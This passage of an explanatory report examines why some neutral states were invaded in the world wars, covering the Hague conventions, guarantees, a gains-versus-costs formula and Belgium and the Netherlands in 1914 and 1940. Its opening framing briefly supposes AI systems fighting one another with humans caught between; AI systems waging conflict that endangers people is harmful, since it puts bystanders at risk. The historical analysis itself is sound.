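# The fate of neutral states in the world wars, and what it suggests for bystanders between AI powers

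## What neutrality meant, and which neutrals were invaded

Neutrality is the legal status of a state that takes no part in a war between others. Most European states were neutral at the start of both world wars, but their fates differed. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 and 1940. The Netherlands and Norway stayed out of the first war, but Germany conquered both in 1940. Switzerland, Sweden and Spain were not invaded in either war.

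Historians usually explain why a great power invaded one neutral state and kept trading with another by looking at whether the territory lay on the way to the enemy or held something worth seizing, whether the invader feared the enemy would get there first, how difficult conquest would be, and how useful the country was to both sides as a neutral. The same question may arise for states that lie between powers whose armies and economies rest on advanced AI, and it might arise for humans caught between AI systems that fight one another. This section covers the history first, to help judge how far these explanations apply to those cases.

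### The law of 1907

A peace conference at The Hague wrote down the rules of neutrality on land in October 1907, in the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The treaty largely restated existing law, according to the commentary in Refworld's *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907).

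Article 1 makes the territory of neutral powers inviolable. Article 2 forbids belligerents, the states at war, to move troops or convoys of munitions or supplies across it, and Article 5 forbids the neutral to allow this. A government that lets one side's troop trains through therefore breaks the law, as does the side that sent them, and the convention makes no exception for a government that gave way under threat. The sick and wounded may cross if their trains carry no soldiers fit to fight and no war material. If a belligerent's troops take refuge in the country, the neutral must intern them.

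Trade is much freer. Under Article 7 a neutral need not stop private firms from exporting arms, munitions or anything else of use to an army. If it does restrict such exports, Article 9 requires it to restrict them equally for both sides. A companion convention on naval war, which Worley summarises in *How coherent were the European neutrals in the context of British diplomacy*, forbids the neutral state itself to supply ammunition or war material of any kind to a belligerent. A neutral country could therefore still be of considerable use to a belligerent, since its private factories could lawfully sell shells to Germany even though its state arsenals could not.

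Under Article 10, a neutral that resists a violation of its territory, even by force, does not commit a hostile act and remains neutral.

Under Article 20, the convention applies only if every belligerent has joined it, so a single outsider in the war meant it did not apply, though the older customs behind it remained. It also sets no penalty for a belligerent that invades a neutral. On 23 May 1939 Hitler told a military conference that Germany must occupy the Dutch and Belgian air bases by force and that "declarations of neutrality must be ignored", according to *Switzerland, the Low Countries, and Scandinavia in The World in March 1939*, a review of the small states' pre-war position. By Worley's reckoning, every surviving neutral also broke at least one article of the two conventions during the Second World War.

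### Armed neutrality, guarantees and non-belligerency

The law obliges a neutral to keep belligerents out, which is hard to do without an army. Some states therefore chose armed neutrality, meaning that they kept an army and declared that they would resist any invader. A Swiss statement carried in the newspaper report *Swiss Neutrality* in March 1938 promised that the Swiss would keep their independence "at a cost of shedding their blood". Belligerents could also demand that neutrals defend themselves. According to the historian Neville Wylie in *Victims or actors*, Berlin announced three days after war began in 1939 that it would respect neutrality only where governments provided for the adequate defence of their airspace. None of the neutrals had the equipment to do that.

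Other neutrals had guarantors among the great powers. A guarantor is a power that has undertaken by treaty to defend a state's neutrality, and Belgium is the classic case. Article 7 of the *Treaty of London, 1839* made it "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and bound it to observe that neutrality towards all other states. The article was in a treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands. Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia signed a parallel treaty with Belgium, which gave the article the same force as if it were in their own text, according to the preamble to The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*.

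That preamble dates from August 1870, when France and Prussia, both neighbours of Belgium, had just gone to war. Britain signed new treaties instead of relying on its old promise, one with Prussia on 9 August and a matching one with France two days later, published in The London Gazette as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*. Britain agreed that if either country invaded Belgium, it would help the other defend it, but neither did. Most treaties lapse when the states that signed them fight each other, but as the lawyer Erle Richards noted in his introduction to Oakes and Mowat (1918), a collection of nineteenth-century treaties, a treaty that neutralises a territory takes effect when war breaks out.

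Switzerland had the same kind of promise from the same five powers, in an act of 20 November 1815, reprinted as *Convention Between Austria, France, Great Britain, Prussia and Russia* (1909). They declared that Switzerland's permanent neutrality and inviolability were in "the true interests of European policy", as translated in Arnoldson's *Pax mundi*. A later Swiss diplomatic paper in Dodis, the edition of Swiss diplomatic documents, stresses that the powers acted at Switzerland's own request. They had agreed on Swiss neutrality at Vienna earlier in 1815. King's Collections' *Swiss neutrality* recounts that they then suspended it until they had beaten Napoleon, partly so that their own armies could march through Switzerland.

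In August 1914, Belgium and Switzerland had nearly the same legal protection from the same powers, and the powers had neutralised Luxembourg by treaty in 1867. The German Empire, Prussia's successor, invaded Belgium and Luxembourg but not Switzerland. The guarantee alone therefore cannot have kept Switzerland safe.

Non-belligerency, the last variant, has no basis in the Hague rules. Mussolini coined the term in September 1939 to describe Italy, which was aligned with Germany and unready to fight. A non-belligerent stays out of the fighting but openly favours one side. Wylie points out that such a state had no legal protection and depended on convincing the injured party that it was better off leaving things as they were. Spain adopted the status in June 1940, and Wylie applies the term to the United States after it passed the Lend-Lease law on aid to the Allies in March 1941. A non-belligerent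 could be treated better than a neutral. After the summer of 1940 Britain, which was blockading the continent, let Spain stockpile two and a half months' supply of blockaded goods, but allowed neutral Switzerland and Sweden only two months' supply.

### The neutrals of 1914 and 1939

In this report, a neutral state was spared if no belligerent invaded or occupied its home territory. A spared state may still have sold ore to one side, let troops cross by rail or lost citizens to stray bombs. The term does not measure how the population fared, so Denmark does not count as spared even though most Danes survived the German occupation.

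The table counts a state as occupied if its government admitted foreign soldiers under an ultimatum and lost control of the country, as happened in the Baltic states in 1940. It counts a state as spared if the government granted passage or bases but continued to govern, as in Sweden and Portugal. States that chose to enter the war form a separate group, because nobody had to decide whether to invade them as neutrals. The table excludes colonies, so Portugal counts as spared even though Japan occupied Portuguese Timor in 1942.

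| State | Neutral in August 1914: what followed | Neutral in September 1939: what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | Occupied from late 1914, by several armies in turn | Not neutral: under Italian rule since April 1939 |
| Belgium | Germany invaded, August 1914 | Germany invaded, May 1940 |
| Bulgaria | Joined Germany's side, October 1915 | Joined the Axis, March 1941 |
| Denmark | Spared | Germany invaded, April 1940 |
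| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Not yet states | Soviet Union occupied all three, June 1940 |
| Finland | Not yet a state | Soviet Union invaded, November 1939 |
| Greece | Allied troops landed, October 1915; joined the Allies, 1917 | Italy invaded, October 1940; Germany, April 1941 |
| Hungary | Not neutral: at war within Austria-Hungary | Joined the Axis, November 1940 |
| Iceland | Not yet a separate state | Britain occupied it, May 1940 |
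| Ireland | Not neutral: part of the United Kingdom | Spared |
| Italy | Joined the Allies, May 1915 | Joined Germany, June 1940 |
| Luxembourg | Germany occupied it, August 1914 | Germany invaded, May 1940 |
| Netherlands | Spared | Germany invaded, May 1940 |
| Norway | Spared | Germany invaded, April 1940 |
| Portugal | At war with Germany from March 1916 | Spared |
| Romania | Joined the Allies, August 1916 | Lost territory to a Soviet ultimatum, June 1940; joined the Axis, November 1940 |
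| Spain | Spared | Spared |
| Sweden | Spared | Spared |
| Switzerland | Spared | Spared |
| Turkey | Joined Germany's side, autumn 1914 | Spared; declared war on Germany, February 1945 |
| Yugoslavia | Not yet a state (Serbia was at war) | Germany and its allies invaded, April 1941 |

Of the fifteen neutrals of 1914, six were spared, five joined the war and four were invaded or occupied. Greece is a doubtful case among the four, because its prime minister had encouraged the Allied landing while its king opposed it. Of the twenty-two neutrals of 1939, six were spared, four joined the war voluntarily and twelve were invaded or occupied. Germany attacked Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, all spared in the first war, within five weeks in the spring of 1940. The invaders were not all on one side. Britain took Iceland, and the Soviet Union, which was neither Germany's enemy nor an Allied power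 for the first two years of the war, attacked four of the twelve.

Published counts of the neutral states that survived to 1945 differ, mostly because they include different states. Wylie counts five, which Worley names as Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Worley leaves out Turkey because it declared war in February 1945, though he calls the declaration a token gesture. A VoxEU column on the economics of neutrality and Packard's *The European Neutrals in World War II* (1989) both add Turkey, for a total of six. A common reference figure, nine out of twenty, adds four microstates to the same five: Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Vatican City.

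San Marino should not be on the list, because German troops occupied it for some days in September 1944 and it then declared war on Germany. Monaco does not qualify either, since Italian and then German troops held it from November 1942 to September 1944, according to BMMHS's *Twixt War and Peace*. Replacing San Marino with Turkey keeps the total by the strict definition at nine. The figure of twenty is harder to defend, because the table has twenty-two neutrals for 1939 without the five microstates and twenty-seven with them. VoxEU's "dozens" is too high.

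The microstates add little to an explanation of why some neutrals were spared, because nobody's plans depended on a place like Andorra. The cases that need explaining are the six larger survivors and the twelve neutrals that were invaded.

### When invading a neutral pays

The explanations are easier to test against each other if they sit in one comparison. A belligerent gains by invading a neutral when

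V + pD > C + U + R

V is what the belligerent gains by taking the territory, such as a road to the enemy, air and naval bases, or mines. D is the harm the belligerent would suffer if its enemy held the territory instead, and p is the probability that the enemy will take it if the belligerent does not. The other three terms weigh against invasion. C is the troops, time and losses needed to enter the country and hold it afterwards. U is the value of the trade and services that the neutral provides while independent and that an invasion would destroy. R is the reaction of other powers, above all a guarantor that might enter the war.

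Part of this is old. Worley reports that the political scientist Efraim Karsh divided a neutral's policy into a "positive" element, persuading belligerents that its neutrality benefits them, and a "negative" one, making the losses from an attack outweigh the gains. These correspond to U and C. VoxEU's column likewise argues that the neutrals that survived had to combine military defence with economic usefulness, and that Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland would all have lost if Britain or Germany had invaded. C can therefore deter an invasion that the neutral could not defeat, as long as it is high enough to make invading worse for the attacker than leaving the neutral alone.

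A made-up example shows why p matters so much. Suppose V is 2, D is 10, and C, U and R add up to 6. If the belligerent thinks there is a one in five chance that its enemy will move in, the left side is 2 + 2 = 4 and the belligerent stays out. If it comes to think the chance is one in two, the left side is 2 + 5 = 7 and it invades. The neutral's danger rose because one belligerent changed its belief about the other, even though the neutral did nothing, so a declaration of good faith from its government might not help.

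The terms also affect each other. A good army raises C and also lowers p, because the enemy faces the same army. One way to read Berlin's September 1939 warning about airspace is that a neutral that cannot keep the other side's aircraft out is a risk even if it is friendly. A transit concession, which lets one side move troops or goods across the country, gives that side part of V without an invasion, so it has less to gain by invading. But the concession may give the other side a reason to invade.

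The formula has no separate term for the law. Any protection the law gave came through R, which depends on who is already fighting. When Germany demanded passage from Belgium on 2 August 1914, Britain was still at peace, and the 1839 treaty could bring it into the war, as it did two days later. By May 1940 Britain and France had been at war with Germany for eight months, so they could no longer threaten to declare war.

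No government computed this sum, and the letters have no units. The rule only organizes the evidence. With six quantities to adjust, one can explain any invasion after the fact by deciding that V must have been large. We can guard against this by taking the values from what the planners wrote and said before the decision, and by looking for cases that would count against the rule, such as a neutral that was easy to take and lay on the way to the enemy but was left alone. The letters stand for what the invader believed at the time, which was sometimes wrong. Some decisions may not have been calculations at all. Wylie puts much of the blame for neutrality's collapse on ideologies of perpetual struggle that had no place for bystanders, and a government that thought this way could invade even if it expected to lose more than it gained.

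## Territory as a route: Belgium and the Netherlands in 1914 and 1940

Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 mainly because France's border with Germany was so heavily fortified. After losing Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, France built a chain of fortresses from Belfort, near Switzerland, through Epinal and Toul to Verdun. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its General Staff, the army's planning body, wanted to defeat France within weeks and then turn east, since Russia needed longer to assemble its army. Besieging the French forts would have used up that time.

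Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff, proposed a way round the French forts in a memorandum of December 1905, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*. He argued that each of the great fortresses would need a huge siege army, and that a victory at Nancy would gain little because the French could fall back on the lines just behind it. To get round the southern end, Germany would first have to beat Switzerland, and France would not sit idle meanwhile. The stretch from Belfort to Verdun was "almost impossible to take", but the northern fortifications between Mézières and Dunkirk had gaps and were hardly manned. To reach them, Schlieffen wrote, the army would have to violate the neutrality of Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

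He wanted to send the whole attacking force along the northern bank of the Meuse, but that strip had too few roads for so many men and no railways to bring them there. The army therefore had to line up along a front from Metz to Wesel, on the lower Rhine, and swing left through Belgium. Eight army corps, each of roughly 40,000 men, would cross the Meuse downstream of Liège on five roads, and a ninth would join them from upstream.

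Belgium offered route value, meaning its worth to a belligerent as a way to reach the enemy or as a site for bases. This makes up most of V, the gain from taking a territory, in the comparison of gains and costs above. A road through a neutral country is worth only as much as it improves on the next best road. France had raised Belgium's route value by fortifying its border with Germany, and Schlieffen thought every other road into France was close to hopeless.

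Schlieffen expected little trouble from the Belgians. He thought their army would withdraw to Antwerp, where five reserve corps would have to shut it in, though he admitted that five might be too few. Two brigades could watch Liège and another two Namur. Under enough pressure, Belgium might even hand over its fortresses and enjoy the advantages of a bystander. He worried more about the size of the German army, since he wanted at least eight army corps that did not yet exist. Historians still argue over whether he meant the memorandum as a working plan or as a plea for a bigger army.

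### Liège and the ultimatum of 2 August

Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, led the General Staff from 1906 until the German defeat on the Marne in September 1914, and he kept the plan to march through Belgium. He explained his reasons that November in an account that The Spectator (1923) described after his widow published his papers. He wrote that it was as good as impossible to make the French army fight in the open without violating Belgian neutrality. His staff had considered a purely defensive war several times but rejected it each time because Germany would lose the chance to carry the fighting quickly into enemy country.

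The march depended on one railway. The line from Aachen into Belgium ran through Liège, which was ringed by modern forts. Visé had the only crossing of the Meuse between Liège and the Dutch border that was out of range of the forts' guns. Moltke wanted to take the city before the Belgians could dig in between the forts or blow up the line, so he planned to rush it with five brigades at peacetime strength, without waiting for the army to mobilise. According to an April 1923 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, German officers scouted five roads hidden from the outer forts and practised guiding columns along them at night. The Germans took the city on 7 August and the last fort on 16 August. Moltke wrote afterwards that the line through Liège had been the only one available for moving troops.

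The German assault relied on surprise, which left almost no time for diplomacy. On 2 August 1914 the German minister in Brussels handed the Belgian foreign minister a note marked "Very Confidential", reproduced in *German Request for and Belgian Denial of Free Passage through Belgium* (2015). The German government claimed to have reliable information that French troops meant to march through Belgium along the Meuse, and said it feared that Belgium could not stop them without help. But two days earlier France had assured Belgium that French troops would not enter, even if large forces gathered on the border.

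Germany proposed that Belgium observe a "friendly neutrality" that included free passage for the German army, and in return offered to preserve Belgium's independence and integrity, according to the British prime minister H. H. Asquith's summary to the House of Commons in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 August 1914 vol 65 cc1925-7* (1914). If Belgium resisted, Germany would accept no obligations towards it and would leave their future relations "to the decision of arms", as quoted in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*. Belgium refused in a reply dated seven the next morning. *German Request for Free Passage through Belgium, and the Belgian Response* recounts that Germany declared war on France the same day and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

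Moltke had drafted the note himself. He thought Belgium might protest without fighting, so he guaranteed the survival of its monarchy and promised it new territory in return for friendly behaviour. The German Foreign Office struck out the territorial offer before delivery. If Belgium had accepted, Germany would have gained passage through Belgium without fighting. Belgium would have broken its duty to keep belligerents out, and the French would have had good reason to treat it as an enemy.

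### Why Britain's guarantee did not deter Germany

Britain had promised in 1839 to uphold Belgian neutrality, and the German planners knew it. Moltke planned to march through Belgium even though, as he wrote in 1915, he had thought it more than likely that Britain would then join Germany's enemies, particularly because it had declared in 1870 that such an invasion would be a cause for war.

One reason is that Moltke expected Britain to fight in either case. He left open whether it would have entered the war at once if Germany had spared Belgium, but he was sure it would have joined as soon as France was in danger of defeat. A threat deters only if its target can avoid the punishment by complying. R, the reaction of other powers, should therefore include only the extra harm that results from the invasion. If Britain was going to fight anyway, R was close to zero, however powerful the British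 navy was. Moltke wrote these accounts after Britain had declared war, when he had a motive to call its entry inevitable, so they are weak evidence for what he believed in July 1914.

The British army was also small, and Schlieffen had allowed for it in 1905. Under his plan, if the British landed near Dunkirk, Calais or Boulogne, the Germans would halt, defeat them and carry on against the French. Britain's main weapon was a naval blockade, which would take months or years to hurt Germany, and the Germans were planning for a war of weeks.

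The German civilians took the possibility of British neutrality more seriously, but they had no other plan. According to Moltke, the chancellor still believed on 1 August that Britain might stay out. That day a telegram from the German ambassador in London led the Kaiser to think that France would remain neutral, and he told Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. The report in Papers Past quotes Moltke as answering that nobody could improvise the movement of an army of millions, and that the Kaiser would get a mob of armed men without supplies. A threat to fight for Belgium would have had to influence the General Staff years earlier, when it was choosing its route.

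Britain made its position clear very late. On 31 July it asked France and Germany whether each would respect Belgian neutrality. France said yes, and Germany avoided the question. Britain sent its ultimatum on 4 August, the day the German army crossed the border.

The promise was nevertheless serious, partly because defending the treaty also meant keeping Germany away from the coast opposite Britain's own. That evening the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the American ambassador that if Germany acquired Belgium, Holland would follow and then Denmark, as Page (1914) reported to Washington in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*.

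The invasion did Germany more harm than its planners had expected. The Belgian army fought, withdrew to Antwerp as Schlieffen had foreseen, and held the city until October. In September the German First and Second Armies drifted apart on the Marne, east of Paris, and left a gap that Moltke put at 25 kilometres. Three British divisions marched into it, the Second Army pulled back its right wing, and the German advance on Paris ended. Moltke later said that Germany had failed to crush France at the first attempt chiefly because British help came so quickly. He also admitted that he had been wrong to send two corps from the right wing to East Prussia, where the Russians had arrived sooner than he expected. The Kaiser reproached him for invading Belgium at all: "Your attack on Belgium has brought England on my shoulders as an enemy."

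So the guarantee harmed Germany, as intended, but did not protect Belgium, because German planners either discounted the harm or thought they could not avoid it.

### Why Germany left the Netherlands alone in 1914

Schlieffen's route also crossed the Netherlands. His right wing was to pass by Roermond in Limburg, the narrow Dutch province between Belgium and Germany. He thought a treaty with the Dutch was possible, since they had as much to fear from a Britain allied with France as from Germany. By Moltke's account, Schlieffen expected the Dutch to do no more than protest.

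Moltke took the Dutch part out of the plan, which made the advance harder. The First Army, the strongest on the right wing, now had to go south and squeeze through the gap between Aachen and the Dutch border, and Moltke's staff spent years studying how to move whole corps along single roads. Sparing the Netherlands also made the attack on Belgium more hurried, because the Germans now had to take Liège by surprise. Earlier drafts had allowed for an orderly siege, which was possible only if the right wing could go around through Dutch territory in the meantime.

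In his account of the Marne campaign, written in the summer of 1915, Moltke gave three reasons for not invading the Netherlands. The military reason was that he did not believe the Dutch would submit quietly. He thought a hostile Netherlands, with its coast open to a British landing, would draw so many troops away from the German right wing that the wing would lose its force. According to *Bullying the Neutrals* (2013), a chapter on the Netherlands in the First World War, this judgement went back to a study that he and his aide Erich Ludendorff had commissioned in 1907–08. The study concluded that the Dutch army was no match for the German one but could delay the march for a critical period.

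He also had a political reason for Germany to respect Dutch neutrality. If Britain went to war over Belgium in the name of small neutral states, it would be awkward for Britain to then invade the Netherlands, which Germany had left alone.

The economic reason was that Germany would need the Netherlands as a *Luftröhre*, or windpipe. A neutral Netherlands could keep importing by sea and selling to Germany while the British navy closed German ports. Moltke had used the same image in 1911, in his comments on Schlieffen's memorandum, so he did not invent it later to defend himself.

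The windpipe argument doesn't fit well with a plan for quick victory, because Germany would not need Dutch imports if France fell in six weeks. *Bullying the Neutrals* takes the argument as a sign that Moltke doubted the quick victory and saw that the war might become a long struggle between economies and societies. He gave up some of the speed his plan depended on to be safer if it failed.

A British memorandum of January 1911, initialled E. A. C., also concluded that in a war with Britain, a neutral Holland would be in Germany's interest (Foreign Office, 1911). The question arose because the Dutch were thinking of fortifying Flushing, at the mouth of the Scheldt, the river that leads to Antwerp. Forts there could obstruct any British force going to help Belgium.

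Belgium and the Netherlands in August 1914 are about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers. They were neighbours, both had decided to resist, and the German general staff made the plans for both in the same war. Belgium had five guarantors and the Netherlands had none, yet Germany invaded Belgium and not the Netherlands. The larger difference between them was that Germany had no substitute for Belgium as a route into France, but could avoid Dutch Limburg by accepting congestion around Aachen.

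Germany's decisions to invade Belgium and spare the Netherlands were connected, which complicates the comparison. Invading Belgium made war with Britain and a British blockade more likely, and the blockade made a neutral Netherlands much more valuable as a route for imports. In a war that left Belgium alone, Moltke might have cared much less about keeping that route open, but he would also have had no need to cross Limburg.

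Limburg is useful for testing the comparison of gains and losses. It lay on the planned route, and the Dutch could not defend it because their main positions were far away, behind the flooded land in the west. Germany could have crossed it in a day or two. Considering the province alone, one would expect an invasion, but Germany did not invade in 1914. Moltke weighed the value of a route through Limburg against the consequences of war with the whole country, including its ports, army and trade.

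### Dutch trade and Allied pressure, 1914–18

For the Dutch, staying neutral for four years meant selling to both sides while each tried to stop them selling to the other. Klinkert's study of Dutch neutrality from 1890 to 1940, *‘In the interest of peace and quiet in Europe’* (2019), describes what both sides gained from it. Germany got Dutch farm produce and livestock, and a protected north-western flank. Britain could control the North Sea more easily, and Germany could not use the port of Antwerp, since the Scheldt reaches the sea through Dutch waters. Both sides used the country to gather information and send agents into enemy territory. Dutch neutrality also had disadvantages for both. For Britain, it put the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, beyond the reach of its bombers.

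The law gave this trade little protection. According to 1914-1918-online's *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)*, most Dutch experts believed before the war that even a blockade outside Dutch waters would violate the country's neutrality and could be a cause for war. The 1909 London Declaration would have protected neutral shipping, but it never came into force, and the Dutch doubted that it would have any effect in wartime.

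Britain began to stop cargoes bound for the Netherlands that might go on to Germany, and in November 1914 Dutch businessmen responded by founding the Netherlands Overseas Trust, a private company that imported goods under a guarantee that they would not reach Germany. A company did this because the government could not have given the guarantee without favouring one side. The guarantee did not cover food grown in the Netherlands, and much of it went to Germany at high prices. But Dutch farmers needed imported fodder and fertiliser, and from 1916 Britain used this dependence to secure a share of the farm surplus for itself. In March 1918 the United States and Britain seized the Dutch merchant ships lying in their ports.

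By then the windpipe had become much narrower than Moltke had hoped, but Germany still did not invade. Klinkert reports that during the Romanian campaign of 1916, the German High Command was worried about the Dutch army, then the largest neutral army on Germany's borders, and preferred good relations as long as it had no troops to spare. The cost of entry, C, depends on what else the invader needs its troops for, so it was higher during a war on several fronts than it would have been in peacetime.

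The Allies made the same calculation in the spring of 1918. Germany was demanding to move building materials across the Netherlands to Belgium, where its army could use them. The Allies decided at Versailles that Dutch neutrality must continue at all costs, even if the Dutch had to give way. Britain and France had no troops to help the Dutch against a German attack, so a transit concession to Germany was better for them than another front.

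Germany and Britain each kept a plan in reserve for fighting in the Netherlands. Germany's Fall K, from 1916, was an attack from occupied Flanders into Zeeland, the south-western province that controls the Scheldt, with air raids on Dutch bridges and railway yards. Germany would use it only if a British landing was imminent. Britain's Scheme S would have sent a brigade and some aircraft to Zeeland, but only to fight beside the Dutch after a German attack. Neither side moved first, so neither plan was carried out.

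For twenty years, Dutch officers told the public that the army had saved the country, while left-wing politicians denied that it had made any difference. The German evidence supports a view between the two. Moltke's planners feared that the Dutch would delay them, though not that they would defeat them, and in 1916 the High Command had no troops to spare for a campaign against the Netherlands, so a modest army was enough to deter Germany while it was short of time or men.

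### What had changed by 1940

By 1940 aircraft had changed the military value of Dutch territory. In July 1934 Stanley Baldwin, then a leading minister, told the British Parliament that Britain's frontier now lay on the Rhine. He was thinking of German bombers, which would need Dutch territory to attack London. The British Air Staff feared German bases there, and Klinkert found in planners' papers that some thought the best way to protect London would be for Britain to occupy and defend the Netherlands. A German staff paper of August 1938 described control of Belgium and the Netherlands as an extraordinary advantage in an air war against Britain and France.

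Hitler adopted this view more than three months before the war began. On 28 April 1939 he said publicly that he was pleased that several European states had stressed their wish for absolute neutrality. At a conference on 23 May he dismissed such declarations and demanded the Dutch and Belgian air bases. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extract from Minutes of Fuehrer Conference, 23 May 1939* lists Göring for the air force, Raeder for the navy and Brauchitsch for the army among those present. On 27 September, soon after Poland fell, Hitler ordered the western attack and named the Netherlands as essential both for protecting the Ruhr and for a future air war against Britain. On 6 October he spoke in public of Germany's traditional friendship with the Dutch, and on 9 October he signed Directive No. 6, which made the order formal.

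The German army and the Luftwaffe wanted different amounts of the Netherlands. The army still wanted a route through to Belgium and France, and the first plans covered only part of the country. The Luftwaffe wanted the airfields in the centre and west. Göring argued that they were closer to Britain and would allow attacks on the flank of the Belgian and French armies. If Germany left them alone, the British might land there and bomb the Ruhr. A half-occupied country would also leave a threat on the flank of the German advance. Hitler at first showed little interest in the Netherlands, and planners changed the scheme several times that winter. By 10 January 1940 Göring had fully convinced him, and the whole country became a target.

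In 1914 Moltke relied on a neutral Netherlands to cover the German right wing, because he reasoned that Britain could not decently land there and that the Dutch would resist if it did. The German planners of 1939 saw Dutch neutrality as a liability, because they thought the Dutch too weak to keep the Allies out. Klinkert gives this as a reason for the invasion, alongside Hitler's contempt for neutrality as cowardly. The Allied plans that Klinkert describes for 1939–40 were all responses to a German attack. British officers secretly visited Dutch ports to prepare to destroy them, but only in case the Germans invaded. So the German fear that the Allies would move in first was mostly mistaken.

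The Dutch had themselves made invasion easier. Their field army, built to fight in the open, suffered years of cuts after 1918. In 1936 the government and the General Staff agreed privately to concentrate on Fortress Holland, the western heart of the country behind land that the defenders could flood, and in practice to give up the south. They knew the risk. The commander of the field army, Willem Röell, had written in 1933 that with the French and Belgian borders heavily fortified, the next war in western Europe would probably run through the southern Netherlands. Each country that fortified its border made a less fortified neighbour more useful as a route. France's forts had pushed the German route into Belgium in 1914, and now Belgium's forts were pushing it into Dutch territory.

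There is less direct evidence on how much Germany still valued the Netherlands as a "windpipe" for imports. By 1939 Germany had seen how far Britain could cut Dutch imports, and its pact with the Soviet Union that August opened a supply route from the east. Conquest would also give Germany whatever stocks the Netherlands held. That autumn, British intelligence officers began an inventory of Dutch raw materials that Germany could use. U, the value of a neutral's trade and services, was likely lower than in 1914.

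Britain was already at war, so the threat of British intervention was gone too. The British government had considered making that threat during an invasion scare in early 1939, by declaring that it would treat a German attack on the Netherlands as a cause for war. When the Dutch prime minister, Hendrikus Colijn, heard of this, he refused to discuss it and ended the talks, because he feared Berlin would see the declaration as a breach of Dutch neutrality.

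### Belgium's return to neutrality

Belgium had given up neutrality after 1918. It made a military agreement with France in 1920 and joined the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had closed to its army, and nobody stopped it. That October Belgium announced that it would return to neutrality. In April 1937 Britain and France released it from its Locarno obligations but still promised to defend it, and that October Germany promised to respect its territory.

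Neutrality weakened Belgium's defence. Joint planning with the French staff ended and only some contacts remained, although French generals expected to fight in Belgium and needed to know where. The Belgians and the Dutch did not plan together either, which left a gap between their armies in the southern Netherlands. In January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium with parts of the invasion plan on board. Britain and France asked to move their troops in, but Belgium refused to admit them before Germany attacked.

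The Dutch were at least as strict. They deposited their operational plans at their legations in London and Paris in November 1939, but Allied officers could read them only once a German attack had begun. In April 1940 the British attaché in The Hague, who had hoped for real cooperation, called this attitude suicidal and "a blind adherence to out-of-date ideas". Informants in Germany gave the Dutch accurate warnings right up to May.

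Both governments' refusal to admit Allied troops made some sense at the time. Hitler kept postponing the attack during the winter, and letting the troops in would have meant giving up any chance that he would change his mind. It would also have confirmed German fears of an Allied move into the Low Countries. But the refusal meant that British and French troops would have to leave prepared positions and meet the Germans in the open, on ground they had not been allowed to fortify.

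France tried to make up for the Dutch gap on its own. From November 1939 its planners added the southern Netherlands to the area their troops would enter if Germany attacked, and in early 1940 they adopted the Breda variant, an advance as far as the Dutch town of Breda. They assigned it to a strong mobile army that would otherwise have been in reserve, and that army was far away when the main German attack came further south.

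It is hard to say whether an Allied army already in Belgium would have deterred Germany. By the autumn of 1939 Hitler had decided to fight France despite the prospect of a hard campaign. Allied troops on Belgium's border with Germany might have slowed the Germans, but they might also have been easier to trap because they were further forward.

### The campaigns of May 1940

Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg together on 10 May 1940. It had changed its plan since the winter. British and French commanders expected the main attack to come through central Belgium, as in 1914, but it came further south, through the Ardennes forest in south-eastern Belgium and northern Luxembourg (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *German Invasion of Western Europe, May 1940*). German tanks broke through and drove to the coast, cutting off the Allied armies that had gone north to defend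 the Low Countries.

The Dutch campaign lasted five days. Dutch intelligence had told the British that the eastern front of Fortress Holland could hold for that long, but the Germans got in from the south. Their paratroopers landed behind the flooded land and seized key bridges, which made much of the fortress's protection useless. The Dutch beat off an airborne attack on The Hague that was meant to capture the government, and the queen and her ministers escaped to London. On 14 May German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing between 800 and 900 people and destroying 25,000 homes. The Dutch commander surrendered that afternoon after the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht too, though troops in Zeeland fought on until 17 May. About 2,300 Dutch soldiers, more than 3,000 civilians and around 2,200 German soldiers were killed.

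The Belgian army held out for eighteen days, until King Leopold III ordered it to surrender on 28 May. The usual figures are about 6,000 Belgian soldiers killed and more than 15,000 wounded. German losses in Belgium are hard to separate from those in France, because the same armies fought in both. France signed an armistice on 22 June, so this time the route through the Low Countries gave Germany the quick victory that Schlieffen had wanted.

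### How far location decides

Germany invaded Belgium in both wars, which fits the common explanation that the fate of the Low Countries followed from their position between great powers. The Netherlands is harder to explain this way, because its position was the same in 1914 and 1940 but Germany invaded it only in 1940.

A neutral country's location matters because of how a belligerent can use it. In 1914 Dutch territory offered Germany a wider road to France and a coast to trade through. Moltke could do without the wider road, but he thought Germany needed the trade. In 1940 Dutch territory offered airfields within reach of London, which Germany could get only by seizing them. A country can sell food, carry goods and even let trains through while remaining neutral, but it cannot easily lend its airfields for the bombing of a third country. This may be the most important difference between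 the two wars, because it meant that Germany could no longer get what it wanted from the Netherlands by leaving it alone.

Germany invaded Belgium in both wars but used its territory differently. In 1914 the main German armies marched through the middle of the country. In 1940 the German advance there helped to draw the Allies north while the main tank force went through the Ardennes. Belgium would probably have been invaded under either plan, but a defence built to block the 1914 route was in the wrong place to stop the main attack in 1940.

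Comparing the two wars cannot show how much each change contributed, because too many things changed together. By 1940 aircraft had longer range, the Dutch army had fallen behind and Britain was already in the war. The German government was also far more willing to break its word. Moltke had broken a treaty over Belgium, but in August 1914 he solemnly promised the Dutch envoy in Berlin that Germany would respect Dutch neutrality, and Germany kept that promise for four years because Dutch neutrality was useful. Hitler gave his assurance of October 1939 nine days after he had ordered the attack.

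## Invading first to keep the enemy out: Norway, Denmark and the neutrals the Allies occupied

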